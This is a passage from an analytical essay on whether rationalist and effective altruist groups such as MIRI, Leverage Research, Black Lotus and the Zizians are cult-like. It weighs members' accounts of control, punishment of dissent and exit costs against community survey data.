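Hinton fears AI without having friends in Berkeley who fear it, so group pressure can't be the whole explanation. It could still explain why a particular 22-year-old in a group house is afraid, or how afraid he is. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 per cent and thinks MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99. Someone who agrees with Hinton that the problem is unsolved has no particular reason to accept the higher number, and an ethnographer could fairly ask what makes MIRI's staff so certain.

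The community could be right about AI and still treat its members badly. A real danger could even make their treatment worse, because it gives a leader a much better excuse for asking people to give up sleep, friends or the right to ask questions. MIRI's reasons for secrecy in 2017 may look better now than they did then, but Jessica Taylor still had to work there without knowing what her colleagues were doing.

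## What the accounts show about pressure and control

Taylor's complaint about secrecy at MIRI doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous, and people who call their own group a cult usually have similar complaints. *What makes something a cult?*, by Travis M., analyses answers from 1,528 users of Clearer Thinking's online tool for rating how cult-like a group is. Among those who rated a group they belonged to or had left, the trait most strongly correlated with calling it a cult was discouraging members from looking for information elsewhere. Unusual predictions about the future had the weakest correlation of the fifteen traits, at 0.36. People who have decided they were in a cult may remember it as more controlling than it was, so these figures can't prove what makes a group harmful. But they suggest that members and ex-members who use the word mostly mean control, whereas Becker's comparison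 with religion is mostly about belief.

### Obedience to a leader

Black Lotus is the clearest case of control, because people who had been close to the camp told Brennan how much control Brent Dill had over its members. The evidence about Leverage Research conflicts, since Emily Crotteau blamed Geoff Anders while Brennan's interviewees blamed no single person. Nobody has published good evidence that LaSota gave the Zizians orders.

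Taylor reports a milder kind of deference around MIRI, where people pressed her to respect Eliezer Yudkowsky's judgement but came nowhere near making her obey him. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls Anna Salamon objecting that Michael Vassar was causing someone at the institute to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that people who stopped agreeing on a leader would lose the will to act. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar encouraged only downvotes. Someone else told Taylor that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. Taylor adds that Yudkowsky would reject that argument.

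The wider community may have too little leadership to protect its members. In a 2025 discussion on *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, Lopez compared it with a Mormon ward, a congregation whose bishop gives almost every active member a job. A bishop can abuse his position, but a ward has someone whose job is to notice when a household is in trouble. Salamon replied that perhaps no rationalist sees looking after the community as their main duty. She had felt some of that duty in CFAR's early years and had spent more than 200 hours on cases of psychosis, but she mostly stopped around 2018. She believes that many of the bad episodes happened at the edges of the community, in group houses where most people were unemployed.

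### Punishment for dissent

Dill dealt with objectors by sending them the one follower who agreed with him. According to Zoe Curzi's essay, people leaving Leverage signed an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of it. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign such an agreement at MIRI, though the institute had pressed members to sign a non-disclosure agreement years earlier, during a legal dispute. Executives did discourage her from revealing things that might hurt the "brand" of MIRI or CFAR. She became so afraid of retaliation that she imagined a MIRI executive assassinating her. She calls this paranoid and says she would have bet heavily against it happening. Her fear is evidence of how MIRI felt to her, but we would need other evidence to know whether it punished its critics.

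Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, describes what happened after she published the memoir on LessWrong. Its score was above +200 when Scott Alexander commented that she had left out Vassar's influence on her breakdown. The score then fell to +61, while his comment rose to +382. This might discourage others from speaking up, though readers were entitled to change their minds about her argument after Alexander gave them a rival explanation, and losing votes is a much smaller penalty than losing a job or a home.

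Émile Torres has a stronger complaint, because the Future of Life Institute removed articles by Torres from its website. The managers who denounced Bankman-Fried at Alameda fared much better. How critics fare evidently depends a great deal on whom they criticise and what that person controls.

### Demands for money

According to Brennan, Dill persuaded some followers that almost any amount of money was worth spending to cure his depression. Members of the wider movements face much gentler requests. Effective altruists who pledge a tenth of their income do so voluntarily, and CFAR charges for its workshops as other training companies do. LessWrong's 2024 reader survey, the latest with results listed in LessWrong's *Surveys*, had 279 respondents. Of the 246 who answered a question about Lightcone, which runs the site, 82 per cent had never given it money, and only 5 per cent had given what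 they considered a significant amount.

Because a few rich donors pay many members' salaries, what members could lose is a better sign of pressure than what they give.

### Control of housing, work and relationships

Brennan and Laurenson had different sources and sympathies, but both describe researchers who depended on Leverage in nearly the same way. Leverage even handled their mail. Brennan adds that Leverage disliked dismissing people and moved them between research groups instead, so it kept some people its methods were harming and some who were hurting others. The groups also hid their research from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't check the rest. Rationalists outside Leverage unintentionally made this isolation worse, because they disapproved of Leverage and its staff had to defend it at parties, so the staff went to fewer of them.

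FTX combined home, work and friendship in a similar way for the four effective altruists in Lewis's book. The community plays a much smaller part in the lives of most LessWrong readers. In the 2024 survey, 81 per cent of respondents had never found a job or an employee through it, about 65 per cent never went to its meetups, and 9 per cent had been in a relationship with someone they met there. Only 20 per cent preferred polyamory, which has contributed much to the accusation that the community is a "sex cult", and about 6 per cent had more than one partner.

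These figures cover readers of a website, only half of whom live in the United States, so they are weak evidence about the Berkeley houses that Chivers placed at the centre of his circles.

### The cost of leaving

*Twist how beliefs may come and go*, from the university-based research centre CREST, uses the term "exit costs" for everything a member has invested and sacrificed. They build up over time, but people can still overcome them. Exit costs were very high at Leverage and low for Sarah, the volunteer who left the London effective altruists.

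Other people give up a lot by choice when they leave. In a farewell post on the EA Forum, one disillusioned member described leaving nearly all the movement's group chats and breaking off many friendships. Leaving was painful, but nobody had forbidden it, and afterwards the writer felt better and their hands had stopped shaking.

Brennan knows of no former Zizians, which is worrying even for such a small group. Several people told Brennan that the main sign of someone joining was that they vanished from the internet for a few months, and that the next news of them was that the police wanted them for murder.

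CREST also cautions that people who leave a group on bad terms tend to remember it more darkly, especially if their new friends disapprove of it, while people who leave happily tend to remember it more favorably. It adds that coercive control is fairly rare compared with stories of mind control. These differences in memory are a reason to interview both kinds of leaver, as Laurenson did, but not to doubt that James Dama had panic attacks.

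### Surveys of the people who stayed

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which 2,078 people answered in 2024. On average, they rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.1 out of 10. About 86 per cent thought they were likely to be involved in three years, and fewer than 5 per cent thought it unlikely. Thirty-seven per cent said that contact with the movement or its ideas had improved their mental health, and 14 per cent said it had made their mental health worse.

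Among the more engaged members, 40 per cent felt better and 18 per cent felt worse, compared with 33 and 9 per cent of the less engaged. The more engaged were therefore about twice as likely to report feeling worse, though this may be partly because people who are already struggling become more involved.

*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a survey of 398 effective altruists, taken about a year after FTX collapsed. Over the previous year, 39 per cent had become less engaged and 29 per cent more engaged. Only 5.5 per cent had stopped going to events and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating, while 31 per cent still promoted the ideas but no longer called them "EA". Wiaterek's theory of a lifestyle movement would lead us to expect this kind of withdrawal.

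Three-quarters of the respondents explained what dissatisfied them. A fifth of these named the movement's leaders as a very important reason for their dissatisfaction, with complaints that included poor accountability and too much central power. Fewer than 1 per cent gave Wytham Abbey, which Torres emphasizes heavily, as a very important reason.

People who have left the movement, or nearly left, seldom answer any of these surveys, a serious weakness that Moss and colleagues acknowledge. About 40 per cent fewer people took the EA Survey in 2024 than in 2022, and nobody knows how many of the missing had quit the movement and how many were tired of surveys. A large survey can also obscure serious harm in a small group. If all 45 or so people at Leverage had answered the EA Survey and given the lowest possible marks, they would have been 2 per cent of the sample.

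### From a few groups to the whole community

In *The Zizians and the rationalist death*, the journalist Max Read calls rationalism a "breeding ground" for groups that are cult-like at best, though he doesn't think it necessarily leads to violence. He reasons that one such splinter group might be bad luck, but several suggest a common cause in the wider community. Brennan partly agrees.

An investigator can sometimes find a cause without knowing any rates. If doctors find the same rare bacterium in three sick people from one town, they don't need to know how often people fall ill elsewhere. The Zizians' rule of escalation is a little like that bacterium, because few people outside rationalist circles have heard of the decision theory behind it. But Dill took his framework partly from a roleplaying game, and Anders had his own theory of the mind. The groups shared more general features, such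 as endless psychological analysis and a sense of enormous importance. Brennan acknowledges that many Bay Area groups with no link to rationalism have been obsessed with psychology too.

Salamon has some evidence that CFAR contributed to the harm. She persuaded it to drop internal double crux, the exercise she had led Chivers through, because several cases convinced her that it tended to make people less healthy, especially if they used it often. Still, she thinks most of those who came to harm were experimenting with drugs and other "weird/cool/powerful" things, rather than using CFAR's techniques as such.

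The common cause could also be the kind of person who joins. An event organiser in the same discussion suspected that rationalists have more psychotic episodes than other people, but admitted knowing neither rate. The organiser's first explanation was that people willing to question everything are less stable to begin with. Lopez accepted this but replied that something still has to set off each episode, and that rationalist ideas often seem to be involved. In the debate over Taylor's memoir, another reader suggested that rationalists simply hear about more breakdowns because their gossip reaches so many people.

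Showing that the community is unusually dangerous would require comparing it with similar ones, which nobody has done. Suppose that 4,000 rationalists have produced six harmful groups, or 1.5 per 1,000 people, and that the same region has 20,000 keen meditators. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

| Harmful groups among the meditators | Rate per 1,000 people | How the rationalists compare |
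|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | Three times the rate |
| 30 | 1.5 | The same rate |
| 60 | 3 | Half the rate |

The rationalists have six harmful groups in every row, so we can't tell from that number alone whether they are worse than the meditators. Uneven publicity can also distort the comparison. If the meditators really have 30 such groups but reporters discover only ten, while all six rationalist groups become famous, the rationalists will seem three times as dangerous even though the two communities are equally dangerous.

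The real figures are very uncertain, and Brennan's rough count of strange groups includes harmless ones. Salamon puts the Bay Area's "rationalist-adjacent" community at several thousand people, but *ACX Survey Results 2025* covers nearly 6,000 readers of Alexander's blog, most of whom have probably never seen a group house. A researcher could choose several Bay Area subcultures in advance, define what counts as a harmful group and search equally hard in each. Looking at rationalists in other cities would also help, because they have read the same Sequences and should have similar groups if the text is mainly to blame.

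### Facts and the word "cult"

The authors agree on more than their tone suggests. Morris and Habryka both criticise Laurenson's report but mostly accept its facts. Brennan could accept all of Torres's evidence about leaders' money and honesty and still think most group houses are pleasant places to live.

Some of the remaining disagreements are about facts. Old messages might show whether Leverage spied on other organisations. Taylor and Alexander disagree about what caused several breakdowns, and the people who had them may know things that neither writer does. A trial may reveal whether LaSota told anyone to commit a crime.

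More evidence would do little to settle the argument over whether to call the community a cult. Taylor rejects the word even though she describes far worse things than Karpf, who comes close to accepting it.
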